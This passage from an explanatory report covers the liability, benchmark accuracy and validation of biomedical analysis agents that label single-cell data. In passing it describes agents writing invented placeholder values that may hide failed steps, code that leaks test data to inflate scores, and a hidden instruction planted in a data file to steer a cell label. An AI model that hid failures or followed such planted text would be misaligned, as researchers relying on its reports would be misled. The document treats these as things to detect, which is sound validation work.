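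The two versions also differ in who else could be liable. A model is a component of the agent, so if the model was defective, the patient could claim the full amount from its provider instead of the company. The provider would avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design, for example because the company passed on a single answer without checking it. That defence may well succeed for a general-purpose model that nobody sold as a diagnostic tool. If the provider had to pay, it could try to recover some of the money from the company, and only then would the contract between them matter.

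The volunteers who wrote the loading tool would not be liable to the patient under the directive, because it does not apply to open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The company would be liable for their bug, because it built the tool into a commercial product. A hospital that assembled the agent itself could also be liable. The directive counts someone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and its preamble treats products made for publicly funded services as having a business character.

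### The same label in a research laboratory

If the company sold the agent only for research and a laboratory published the wrong label, most of these rules would not help the laboratory. The AI Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Product Liability Directive would not compensate the laboratory for a retracted paper or a lost grant, because the laboratory is an organisation and its loss is purely financial. It would not cover overwritten raw data either. The laboratory would be left with its contract, in which it may have agreed to check the output, and national negligence law.

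The Cyber Resilience Act, however, could now apply, because the agent is no longer a diagnostic product. If the company learned that an outsider had exploited the gene-dropping bug, it might have to report this within 24 hours, even though nobody was hurt. It would not have to report a chance error, however many laboratories the error had misled. If the laboratory had used a free agent from a university that did not supply it commercially, even the exploited bug would probably not require a report.

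A research error can affect a patient years later if a doctor relies on the published label. The patient could try to claim against the agent's manufacturer, but a court would have to consider whether anyone could reasonably have foreseen medical use of a research tool's output. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear.

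## How often biomedical analysis agents are wrong

The best biomedical analysis agents now answer about 80% or more of short questions about biological data correctly. When told which methods to use, they reproduce about half of the results of a whole published study. When they have to choose the methods themselves, they reach the right answer in only a quarter to a third of the hardest tests. Most of these tests were designed by companies that build agents or models.

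### Where errors enter an analysis

Suppose a laboratory has sequenced RNA from tumour cells, some of them treated with a drug, and asks an agent which genes the drug affects. The agent inspects the files and writes code that matches the sequenced fragments to a reference genome. It then counts the fragments for each gene, compares the counts between treated and untreated cells, and writes a conclusion.

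Stanford's Biomni selects from 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, drafts a plan and revises it as results come in. An error can occur at any step, and Biomni's developers found that it took between 6 and 24 steps on average, depending on the kind of task.

| Stage | Example of an error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Matching fragments to genes | The agent takes the genome from one version of the reference and the gene positions from another | It credits fragments to the wrong genes |
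| Combining tables | One table lists genes by name and the other by database number, and the conversion loses some | Genes disappear from the analysis |
| Building a predictor | The agent chooses the most informative genes using all patients, including those it will test the predictor on | The leaked test data make the predictor look too accurate |
| Statistical test | The agent treats 10,000 cells from three patients as 10,000 independent observations | Chance differences look significant |
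| Conclusion | The agent presents a correlation as a cause | The report claims more than the data support |

The code can run to the end without a warning in all five cases.

An agent can analyze data well and still overstate its conclusions. Kosmos, an agent from the company Edison Scientific, studied chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and closely matched the original researchers' measurements. It then ruled out one explanation for the changes, which was that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch. But Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Kosmos* that the data could not show how fast the brain was making anything, because the measurements covered only the amounts present at one moment.

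### Short questions

Results from before 2025 are outdated, because most benchmarks then tested knowledge or brief analyses, and much stronger models have replaced the ones they measured. One of those benchmarks, LAB-Bench, was still in use when the Biomni agent appeared in June 2025. Biomni performed close to human experts on it, correctly answering 74.4% of database questions (experts scored 74.7%) and 81.9% of questions about DNA and protein sequences (experts scored 78.8%). On 52 harder biomedical questions from another test, Humanity's Last Exam, Biomni scored 17.3%, compared with 6.0% for the underlying model alone.

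All of those questions were multiple-choice. Biomni's developers also tested it on eight more realistic tasks, including labelling cells, and reported an average relative gain of 43% over a general coding agent. That could be a rise from 10% to 14% or from 60% to 86%, so it doesn't show how often Biomni was wrong.

In BixBench, a 2025 benchmark, agents analyse real datasets and answer short questions about them. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, a later preprint, puts the original scores at about 17 to 21%. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) reports much higher scores from February 2026, but also finds that many of the apparent errors were mistakes in the benchmark. Some questions were ambiguous, and some reference answers were wrong, for example because the analyst had run a program that needs raw counts on already normalised data.

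Phylo selected 50 questions, corrected those that needed it and tested the same agents again.

| Agent | Full BixBench | 50 verified questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab (Phylo's own product) | 52.2% | 88.7% |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% |

Corrected wording and answers can't explain the whole rise in scores. According to the dataset's description, *BixBench-Verified-50*, Phylo revised 17 of the 50 questions. Going from failing all 17 to passing them all would raise an agent's score by only 34 points, and the top two agents gained about 36. The 50 questions must also have been somewhat easier for these agents than the full set, as one would expect after Phylo removed the worst ones.

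General models have since caught up with Biomni Lab's score. The preprint reports 88% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Claude Opus 4.7, both with added instructions for scientific work. With only 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 88% runs from about 76% to 94%. LLM Stats lists OpenAI's self-reported score of 80.5% for GPT-5.5 on BixBench. That score is comparable with Phylo's only if OpenAI used the same questions and open-answer format.

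Newer benchmarks give similar results. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes a set of open-ended investigations of real datasets. In Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a ranking dated 5 November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6% and GPT-6 Astra with 79.3%. On CompBioBench, a benchmark from Genentech and Roche, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% overall and 69% on the hardest questions, according to the news item *Anthropic's Claude Surpasses PhD Experts in Bioinformatics with BioMysteryBench* (2026).

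### Whole studies

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much longer tasks. It gave them the raw data and research question from each of 20 published studies, with instructions on which methods to use. The agents had up to 24 hours per study to produce files such as tables of gene counts or lists of affected genes. Across all 20 studies, they had to produce 138 files. An attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average.

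A program compared each file with the published one. It scored how well features such as the rows, columns and numbers agreed, each from 0 to 1, and multiplied the scores. A file passed if the product was at least 0.8. This is fairly strict, because a file with scores of 0.93, 0.93 and 0.92 fails with 0.796. Koch and colleagues chose the threshold after experts rated 25 files. The files that preserved the main biological meaning scored 0.80 on average, so some presumably scored lower, and the benchmark probably fails some usable results.

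In August 2026 the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.48, meaning that 48% of the files in an average study passed. The benchmark's leaderboard, Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), has since added stronger models. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 0.523, a gain of about four points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 (0.515), Claude Opus 5.5 (0.502) and GPT-6 Astra (0.492).

Some failures have little to do with biology. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41, largely because it ignored the required file format in three studies, for example by renaming columns. Without those studies, it would have come second. A biologist would notice a renamed column immediately and could fix it in a minute.

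Average scores fell from 0.37 on studies with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data to 0.10 on those with more than 100. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors can build up more in longer analyses. The time limit and the 500-gigabyte disk may also have contributed, since an agent that runs out of time or disk space cannot finish.

### Single-cell data

Two benchmarks from the company LatchBio cover the kind of data in the cluster 7 example. *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 394 problems from routine single-cell work, each starting just before one step of the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 52.8%. It scored 82.4% on normalisation, which makes measurements from different cells comparable, but 48.2% on naming cell types and 41.4% on finding genes whose activity differs between groups. The last two tasks require more judgment. All eight models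 date from February 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the guidance. Agents received a scientific question and raw or nearly raw data, and had to choose the methods themselves. Each agent tried 21 tasks three times. The best, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 16 of 63 attempts, or 25.4%. It solved eight tasks at least once but only two of them every time, so repeating an analysis would often give a different answer.

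Many wrong conclusions resembled mistakes that a hurried human might make. In one task, agents had to find the T cells most likely to be reacting to a tumour. The best candidates in the data were cells that were physically attached to tumour cells and had multiplied, but agents often chose cells with well-known markers of exhaustion because the literature associates those markers with tumours. In another task, which no agent passed, agents compared tumour cells attached to T cells with tumour cells found alone. They treated the differences as effects of the contact, although the differences might have existed beforehand.

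### Expert checks of Kosmos reports

A benchmark usually grades one answer, but a research report contains dozens of claims. Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. A statement counted as accurate if the scientists could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The statement counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

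| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Syntheses explain what a report's findings mean, so they are often the part a reader remembers. They were probably less accurate than the statements based on data alone, though the estimate of their accuracy is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 77%. Edison Scientific's staff helped run the study and described the three reports as representative. The results are from November 2025 and may not apply to later versions.

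The 21 inaccurate statements are an average of seven per report. Kosmos links every statement to its source, which makes checking easier, but in an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, so most readers will check only a small part of that.

### Silent errors

When an agent's code refers to a column that doesn't exist, the code stops with an error message, and the agent usually tries to fix it. Other errors are silent, meaning the code finishes and produces a plausible result. Phylo gives the example of a neat plot and a ranked list of genes based on the wrong normalisation. It argues that silent errors are the core problem with biology agents, but does not measure how common they are.

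None of these evaluations reports a separate rate for silent errors, but *scBench-Long* comes close because it counts only completed runs. Across all the agents, 943 of 1,068 completed runs (88%) ended in a wrong answer, as did 47 of 63 (75%) for the best agent. A few of these answers may have been visibly malformed, but Diks and colleagues found that the recurring failures were not simple problems with tools. When language models graded the intermediate work, failed runs averaged 58.7%, compared with 75.9% for successful ones. Someone reading the record of a failed run would therefore find plenty of sound analysis in it.

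In *BixBench3*, a language model labelled what had gone wrong in each attempt. Stopping early and retrying the same failed command were about twice as common among the lowest-scoring attempts as overall. Invented or placeholder values were also more common in those attempts, and are especially dangerous because the agent may have written them to hide a failed step. Using the right method with the wrong settings was relatively rare among the lowest-scoring attempts, probably because an agent must get fairly far to make that mistake.

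As agents complete more analyses, a larger share of their remaining errors may be silent. Suppose that out of 100 analyses, 80 are right, 12 stop with an error and 8 give a wrong answer without an error. The laboratory receives 88 results, of which 9% are wrong. A new version of the agent fixes the code in all 12 stopped analyses, but 6 of them now give a wrong answer. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 86%, but 14% of the results the laboratory receives are now wrong.

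The Biomni preprint contains a possible silent error. Biomni analysed wearable-sensor data from 30 people and reported that body temperature rose after meals by 2.19°C on average, and by as much as 15.56°C in one case. A rise of 15 degrees in core temperature would be fatal. If the sensors measured skin temperature, a warm room or a loose sensor might explain the figure, but then it would be weak evidence of how the body responds to food. Biomni's developers present the range as a sign of metabolic differences between people.

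### Altered inputs

Agents can also make errors when someone has altered the data. In one *scBench-Long* task, Diks and colleagues swapped two metadata labels, so that cells captured alone were labelled as attached to a tumour cell, and vice versa. They left the gene measurements unchanged, so an agent could have noticed the mismatch by examining them. Many agents instead changed the result back to fit the expected biology, or followed the data partway and then claimed too much.

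Without results for the same task with correct labels, the test doesn't show how much the swap changed the answers. The test wasn't an attack, but anyone able to edit a dataset could swap its labels in the same way. Unlike the hidden comment about cluster 7, swapped labels contain no instruction, so training a model to ignore injected commands wouldn't protect against them.

### How small errors accumulate

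The earlier formula for repeated attempts also applies to the steps of an analysis. If 12 independent steps each have a 98% chance of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct is 0.98^12, or about 78%. Biomni took between 6 and 24 steps, and over that range the probability would fall from 89% to 62%. To get all 12 steps right 95% of the time, an agent would need to be about 99.6% accurate at each one.

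Steps in a real analysis are rarely independent. If an agent confuses the treated and untreated samples at the start, every later comparison is wrong for the same reason. Such errors cluster in a few analyses, so more of the others are entirely correct. If each of 12 steps is wrong in 2% of analyses, the share of analyses with no errors can range from 76%, when no analysis contains two errors, to 98%, when all the errors fall in the same analyses. If the steps were independent, the share would be 78%, which is close to the worst case.

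A wrong step doesn't always make the final answer wrong. In *BixBench3*, files made directly from raw data passed 30% of the time, files made one step later passed 44%, and files from subsequent steps passed 24%. The middle group did better than the first, which we wouldn't expect if errors simply accumulated. One possible reason is that a list of strongly affected genes can still be correct despite small errors in the counts used to make it. The groups also contain different kinds of files, so their pass rates are only loosely comparable.

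Li and Ho (2026), who work at OpenAI, designed the 129 problems in *GeneBench-Pro* so that a plausible but wrong choice at any of several points leads to a clearly different result. They used simulated data, so they know the right answer to each problem. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, solved 31.5% of the problems. Koch and colleagues put the number of dependent decisions per problem at 3 to 13. If a model were equally likely to get each decision right, independently of the others, a score of 31.5% would correspond to 68% accuracy per decision with 3 decisions, or 91% with 13.

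Li and Ho also found that models often noticed a warning sign but failed to act on it. For example, an agent might remark that a group of samples looks unusual but still include it in the analysis.

To stop errors before they spread, Biomni uses a second copy of the same language model to judge each intermediate output, according to *A Research Agent for All Biology*. If the judge flags a step as made up or as not following a proper procedure, the agent has to repeat it. If the judge caught 80% of errors and the agent always corrected them, an error rate of 2% per step would fall to 0.4%, and the chance of 12 correct steps would rise from 78% to 95%. But two copies of one model are even more likely to share a mistake than the different models that mLLMCelltype combines, so the judge may well approve a wrong label.

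### What a score cannot tell a laboratory about its own data

A benchmark score is an average over datasets, and an agent's accuracy can vary widely among them. In *scBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.6% on data from one sequencing technology and 42.0% on data from another. Workman and colleagues suspect that models do worse on technologies with less public documentation. A laboratory that uses an unusual instrument or studies an unusual tissue could see a much higher error rate than the benchmark average.

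How often an agent is wrong also depends on the laboratory's instructions. The agents in *BixBench3* were told which tools, settings and comparisons to use, whereas a biologist may type only "label the clusters". A model may also have been trained on some of the published datasets and their results, which could make it perform better on a benchmark than it would on unpublished data.

An error rate alone also doesn't show whether the laboratory would do better without the agent. Phylo gave 15 analysis tasks to both agents and people, and graded both their answers and how they reached them. Senior scientists from drug companies scored 68.5, Biomni Lab 65.0, junior scientists 48.5 and Claude Code 47.8. These results are early, and Phylo makes Biomni Lab, but they suggest that many human analyses would also contain mistakes.

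An agent can pass a benchmark problem despite making an error that matters to a particular laboratory. In one *scBench* problem, agents estimate the proportions of five types of blood cell. The correct answer includes 59.0% T cells and 5.0% natural killer cells, and an agent passes if every estimate is within five percentage points of the correct value. An agent that mistook some T cells for natural killer cells and reported 55% and 9% would still pass, even though its estimate for natural killer cells would be nearly double the correct value.

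## How to validate a biomedical agent's result

A benchmark score can't tell a laboratory whether the label on cluster 7 is right. The laboratory has to validate the result itself, by checking it against evidence that doesn't come from the agent and deciding whether it is good enough for its intended use. A thorough procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the question and the acceptance rule.
2. Record the data, code and model versions.
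3. Rerun the code in a clean environment.
4. Run controls with known answers.
5. Compare the result with marker genes, an independent method and independent data.
6. Have an expert decide.
7. Confirm the result in the laboratory, if the decision warrants it.

### Before the agent starts

The laboratory asks the agent which cell type, from a fixed list, each of the 12 clusters belongs to, because "label the clusters" is too vague to test. It also writes down the conditions for accepting each answer. For cluster 7, it might accept "cytotoxic T cells" only if at least half of the cells show active CD3 genes and a second method agrees, and "natural killer cells" only if hardly any cells show active CD3 genes. Otherwise, it would record "undecided". These thresholds are illustrative, and a biologist should set the real ones using known cells measured on the same instrument.

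If the laboratory chooses its rule after seeing the result, it can easily find one that the result meets. If it tries five rules, each with an independent 10% chance of passing a wrong label, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

*AI Security and Safety*, the US Department of Energy's guidance for research teams, recommends recording the model's exact ID, the date, the software versions, the prompts, the source and version of the data, and every action and approval. The model ID matters because a provider can replace a hosted model, and a later run may then give a different answer for no biological reason.

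A laboratory should also record a checksum for each raw data file when the file arrives, and store it where the agent can't write. A checksum is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one digit of the file almost certainly changes the code. The laboratory can recalculate the checksum later to check whether the file has changed, for example because the agent saved a filtered table over it. This won't detect changes made before the file arrived, unless the supplier also published a checksum.

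### Rerunning the analysis

Someone then reruns the agent's saved code in a fresh environment that contains only the recorded software and a read-only copy of the original file. This exposes results that depended on a leftover file, a forgotten manual step or a number somebody typed in, but it does not expose the gene-dropping bug.

A successful rerun doesn't show that the code does what the report claims. Harvard's Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research* warns that an agent can write code that scores well by leaking test data, and advises researchers to read the code behind a reported result.

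Sometimes the model assigns a cell type label by reading a table of marker genes rather than by running code. The laboratory then has to rerun the agent as well as the code. If four of five new runs label cluster 7 as T cells and the original run did not, the original label was probably a chance error. Five identical answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent can make the same mistake every time.

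### Controls

A positive control is a case with a known answer. For cell labels, the laboratory could use blood cells that other researchers sorted by their surface proteins before sequencing, including natural killer cells and cytotoxic T cells. If the laboratory adds these cells to its own file, which lists the CD3 genes twice, the loading tool drops those genes for the controls too. The agent will then probably label known T cells as natural killer cells, which exposes the bug. If the laboratory instead loads the controls from a separate file without duplicate genes, the tool handles them correctly and the agent passes, so the test misses the bug.

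A negative control is a case in which the agent should find nothing. The laboratory can shuffle the cells randomly among the 12 clusters, so that each cluster becomes a mixture of cell types, and ask the agent to label them again. The right answer is "cannot tell". An agent that confidently names 12 cell types is probably relying on what blood usually contains rather than on the measurements.

Renumbering the clusters can also reveal tampering. If the old cluster 7 becomes cluster 3, a label based on gene activity stays with the same cells, but a hidden instruction to call cluster 7 "natural killer cells" now affects a different group. An attacker could avoid detection by describing the target cells by their genes instead. To check for this, the laboratory can delete the comment fields, rerun the agent several times and see whether the label changes.

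Shuffling also works for comparisons between groups of patients. Suppose an agent reports that a drug changes the activity of a gene, based on three treated and three untreated patients. The laboratory can reassign the "treated" labels in every possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one:

p = assignments with a difference at least as large ÷ all possible assignments

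There are only 20 ways to choose three patients out of six, and the real assignment is one of them, so p cannot be smaller than 1/20, or 0.05. If an agent reports p = 0.000001 from these six patients, it may have treated thousands of cells as independent observations.

### Marker genes, other methods and other data

The quickest check on cluster 7 is to look up the CD3 genes in the raw file with software the agent didn't use. This takes a few minutes and would expose the chance error, the hidden instruction and the gene-dropping bug. It would not help if the agent had overwritten the raw file.

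A check on an agent's cell type label has to be as specific as the label itself. *Benchmarking cell type annotation in spatial transcriptomics* tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four datasets, giving each model only the ten most distinctive genes of each cluster, and found that the labels captured broad lineages. But natural killer cells and T cells are both lymphocytes, so an agent can get the lineage right and still mistake one cell type for the other.

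An independent method should work differently from the one it checks. *The Single-Cell Pediatric Cancer Atlas* describes a public collection of tumour data that labels cells with three automated methods, which use different references and approaches. A cell gets a consensus label when two of the three agree. Because labels can differ in detail, the software compares them using the Cell Ontology, a standard hierarchy of cell types. For two different labels, it finds the most specific category that includes both and rejects the result if that category is too broad. "T cell" is specific enough, but "lymphocyte" isn't, so a natural killer cell label and a T cell label would presumably not produce a consensus.

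Comparing labels word for word would create false disagreements, because one method may output "CD8+ T cell" and another "cytotoxic T lymphocyte" for the same cells. *LLM-based cell type annotation harmonization across single-cell studies using GCTHarmony* (Zhang and Ji, 2025) uses a language model's text representations to match such names to standard terms, but this adds another model that can make mistakes.

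Some tools build an outside check into the agent. *CellTypeAgent* has a language model propose several cell types and then uses CellxGene, a database of published single-cell data, to choose among them. This helps guard against invented marker genes, but it is less useful for tumours and other unusual tissue because the database contains only what others have already measured and labelled. Tumours are particularly difficult because most of the suitable public references for two of the atlas's three methods come from normal tissue.

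Independent data can be a second sample from the same patient or another group's measurements of the same tissue. If the suspicious cells appear only in the downloaded file, the laboratory should ask where that file came from.

An expert then uses all this evidence to decide whether the label meets the acceptance rule. If the result is important, the laboratory also tests the cells themselves. Cytotoxic T cells carry the CD3 protein on their surface and natural killer cells do not, so a technician can stain some of the remaining cells with an antibody that binds to CD3 and count how many light up.

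| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Does it reveal tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fixed beforehand | A standard loosened to fit the result | Any error that meets the rule | No |
| Records and checksums | Overwritten data, a changed model | Faults in the file on arrival | Yes, if it happened after the first checksum |
| Clean rerun of the code | Leftover files, missing steps | Bugs in the code or its tools | Sometimes, if someone edited the results |
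| Known cells | General confusion between cell types, and the gene-dropping bug if they share the file | A one-off error on cluster 7 | Rarely, because an attacker can target one cluster |
| Shuffling and renumbering | Labels that don't come from the measurements | Genuine measurements read wrongly | Yes, if an instruction names a cluster |
| Marker genes in the raw file | Chance errors, invented markers, dropped genes | Overwritten or falsified measurements | Yes, for a hidden instruction |
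| Independent method and data | Errors specific to one tool or file | Errors in a shared reference | Yes, if the data come from another source |
| Expert decision | Results that make no biological sense | Plausible errors | Sometimes |
| Staining the cells | Almost any fault in the data, code or model | Swapped sample tubes | Yes, even altered measurements |

### How many correct results are enough

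These checks concern one result. A laboratory that wants to use an agent routinely also needs to know how often it is wrong on data like its own. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

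The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases without an error, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the agent labels all 12 clusters in one dataset correctly, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22% on the error rate, so one perfect analysis is weak evidence that the next will be accurate.

A few errors raise the bound considerably.

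| Cases checked | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

A laboratory that finds an error can't just fix it and count the remaining 299 cases as clean. If it changes the agent's instructions in response, it needs new test cases, because it has adapted the agent to the old ones.

The cases also have to be independent. If all 300 clusters come from ten datasets, a problem with one dataset can spoil 30 labels at once. Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of cases:

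effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of cases per dataset and r is the correlation between errors in the same dataset. With m = 30 and r = 0.1, the 300 clusters provide about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 4%. Testing three clusters from each of 100 datasets is therefore usually better than testing 30 from each of ten.

An overall rate can also hide complete failure on rare classes. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) had language models classify laboratory tests from ChEMBL, a public database of drug research. The models' majority answer matched the database's label in 96% of cases, but no model got more than one test right in either of the two rarest classes. Together, those classes contained only eight of the roughly 1,100 tests, so getting all eight wrong would have lowered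 the overall score by less than one percentage point.

The same study gives a reason to check the reference labels too. In 17 cases, the models' majority answer differed from ChEMBL's label but matched the label in a second database.

Cluster 7 belongs to the group of clusters whose cells could be either natural killer cells or T cells. If a test of 300 clusters includes only 15 from this group, finding no errors puts an upper bound of about 18% on the group's error rate. This bound doesn't cover errors caused by hidden instructions, which need a separate test.

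### When several models agree

Asking a second model takes much less work than assembling 300 known cases. Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of clusters. The table compares the results for 100 clusters when the models give the same wrong answer on six and when their errors are independent. The middle column assumes that the models never give different wrong answers for the same cluster.

| Out of 100 clusters | Same wrong answer on six | Independent errors |
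|---|---|---|
| Both right | 86 | 81 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 6 | At most 1 |
| Different answers | 8 | At least 18 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 6 ÷ 92 = 6.5% | At most 1 ÷ 82 = 1.2% |

If the two models' errors are independent, a biologist who checks only the disagreements will leave at most one error in the agreed labels. If the models share errors, the biologist has fewer disagreements to check but leaves six errors. Agreement helps in both cases, but the second model is less useful the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

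Yang (2026), in *Consensus Annotation Principles*, explains how the package mLLMCelltype uses agreement to label cells:

1. Several models label each cluster separately from its marker genes.
2. The software calculates the consensus proportion, which is the share of models that chose the most common label.
3. If this share is below a threshold, by default 0.5, the cluster counts as controversial. One model then reviews the evidence and counter-arguments for each proposed label and chooses one.
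4. All other clusters receive the most common label without discussion.

The package also reports Shannon entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

entropy = −sum over all labels of q × log₂(q)

Here q is the share of models that assigned a given label. If three of five models assign "natural killer cells" and two assign "T cells", the consensus proportion is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.97. If the other two models instead assign two different labels, the proportion is still 0.6 but the entropy rises to 1.37. A split between two labels suggests that the two cell types are similar, while a split among three suggests that the marker genes are unclear.

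Under the default threshold as Yang describes it, neither pattern leads to a discussion. Even when two models split evenly, the proportion is 0.5, which is not below the threshold. A laboratory that wants a discussion whenever fewer than four of five models agree needs a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8.

A more serious problem arises when every model makes the same mistake. The consensus proportion is then 1 and the entropy is 0, the same as when every model is right. Yang argues this is unlikely because other models probably won't invent the same wrong label independently.

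Research on other tasks gives good reason to doubt that agreement between models shows a cell label is correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. The legal questions had a few fixed options, whereas a model can write almost anything as a cell label. But when two cell types look alike, there may be only one plausible wrong label.

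*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

Models can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified 100 examples of students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other and 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

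A laboratory can measure the overlap between the two models' errors on its own positive controls. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. In the example above, this is 6 ÷ 14, or 43%, for the models with shared errors, and at most 1 ÷ 19, or 5%, for the independent ones. If the figure is high, the laboratory should replace the second model with a method that isn't a language model.

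Some evidence suggests that structured discussion can improve cell labels. *MAT-Cell* (2026) reports that a score for partly correct labels rose from 0.43 with a single model asked once to 0.73 with a system that combined debate between agents and step-by-step reasoning. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the debate. Agents could also talk each other into a shared mistake, so agreement after a debate is not independent confirmation.

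### Do human reviewers notice wrong output?

Both the provider terms and the procedure above rely on a person to catch errors the software misses. Several experiments have tested whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice, and the results are mostly discouraging.

The largest effect comes from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 images alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many images the radiologists rated correctly.

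| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those images wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 30% of the later ones were wrong, so the figures may not apply to a real system.

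Training does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

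Reviewers may miss more errors in routine work because they have less reason to suspect them. In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. At least 13 of the doctors missed each error, according to the PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and no more than 15 did, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

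*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found less cause for concern. Doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help showed no detectable difference, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying its assessments. But the analysis did not measure whether doctors caught wrong advice.

Nobody in these studies checked cell labels, and a biologist with no patient waiting may be more careful. But an agent's report with thousands of lines of code behind it is hard to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Explanations from the AI do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers.

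How a laboratory organises the review can make a difference. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This suggests that other models can help direct a reviewer's attention, even though their agreement is weak evidence that a result is correct. However, a green light might do harm when the models share the same error, and the trial tested the two signals only together, so their separate effects are unknown.

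When checking an agent's cell labels, a biologist can label each cluster from its marker genes before seeing the agent's answer, then compare the two. The laboratory can also measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors and removing them afterwards. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. At a 70% detection rate, an agent that mislabels 10% of clusters would leave about 3% wrong after review, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

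A second reviewer helps more if the two work separately. Two people who each catch 30% of errors would together catch 51% (1 − 0.7²) if they missed errors independently. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, the gain is probably much smaller. DOE advises teams to keep approval requests rare enough that people read them.

### What regulators ask for

Medicines regulators have begun to write down similar procedures for AI, though with other uses in mind. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI models that supply evidence for its decisions about drugs. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* describes its central idea as assessing whether a model's output is credible for one particular use, called the context of use. The process has seven steps. For a company that wants to show that its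 drug increases the number of cytotoxic T cells, they might look like this:

1. Define the question, which is whether the drug increases these cells.
2. Define the context of use. The agent labels the clusters, and a biologist reviews the labels.
3. Assess the risk posed by the model.
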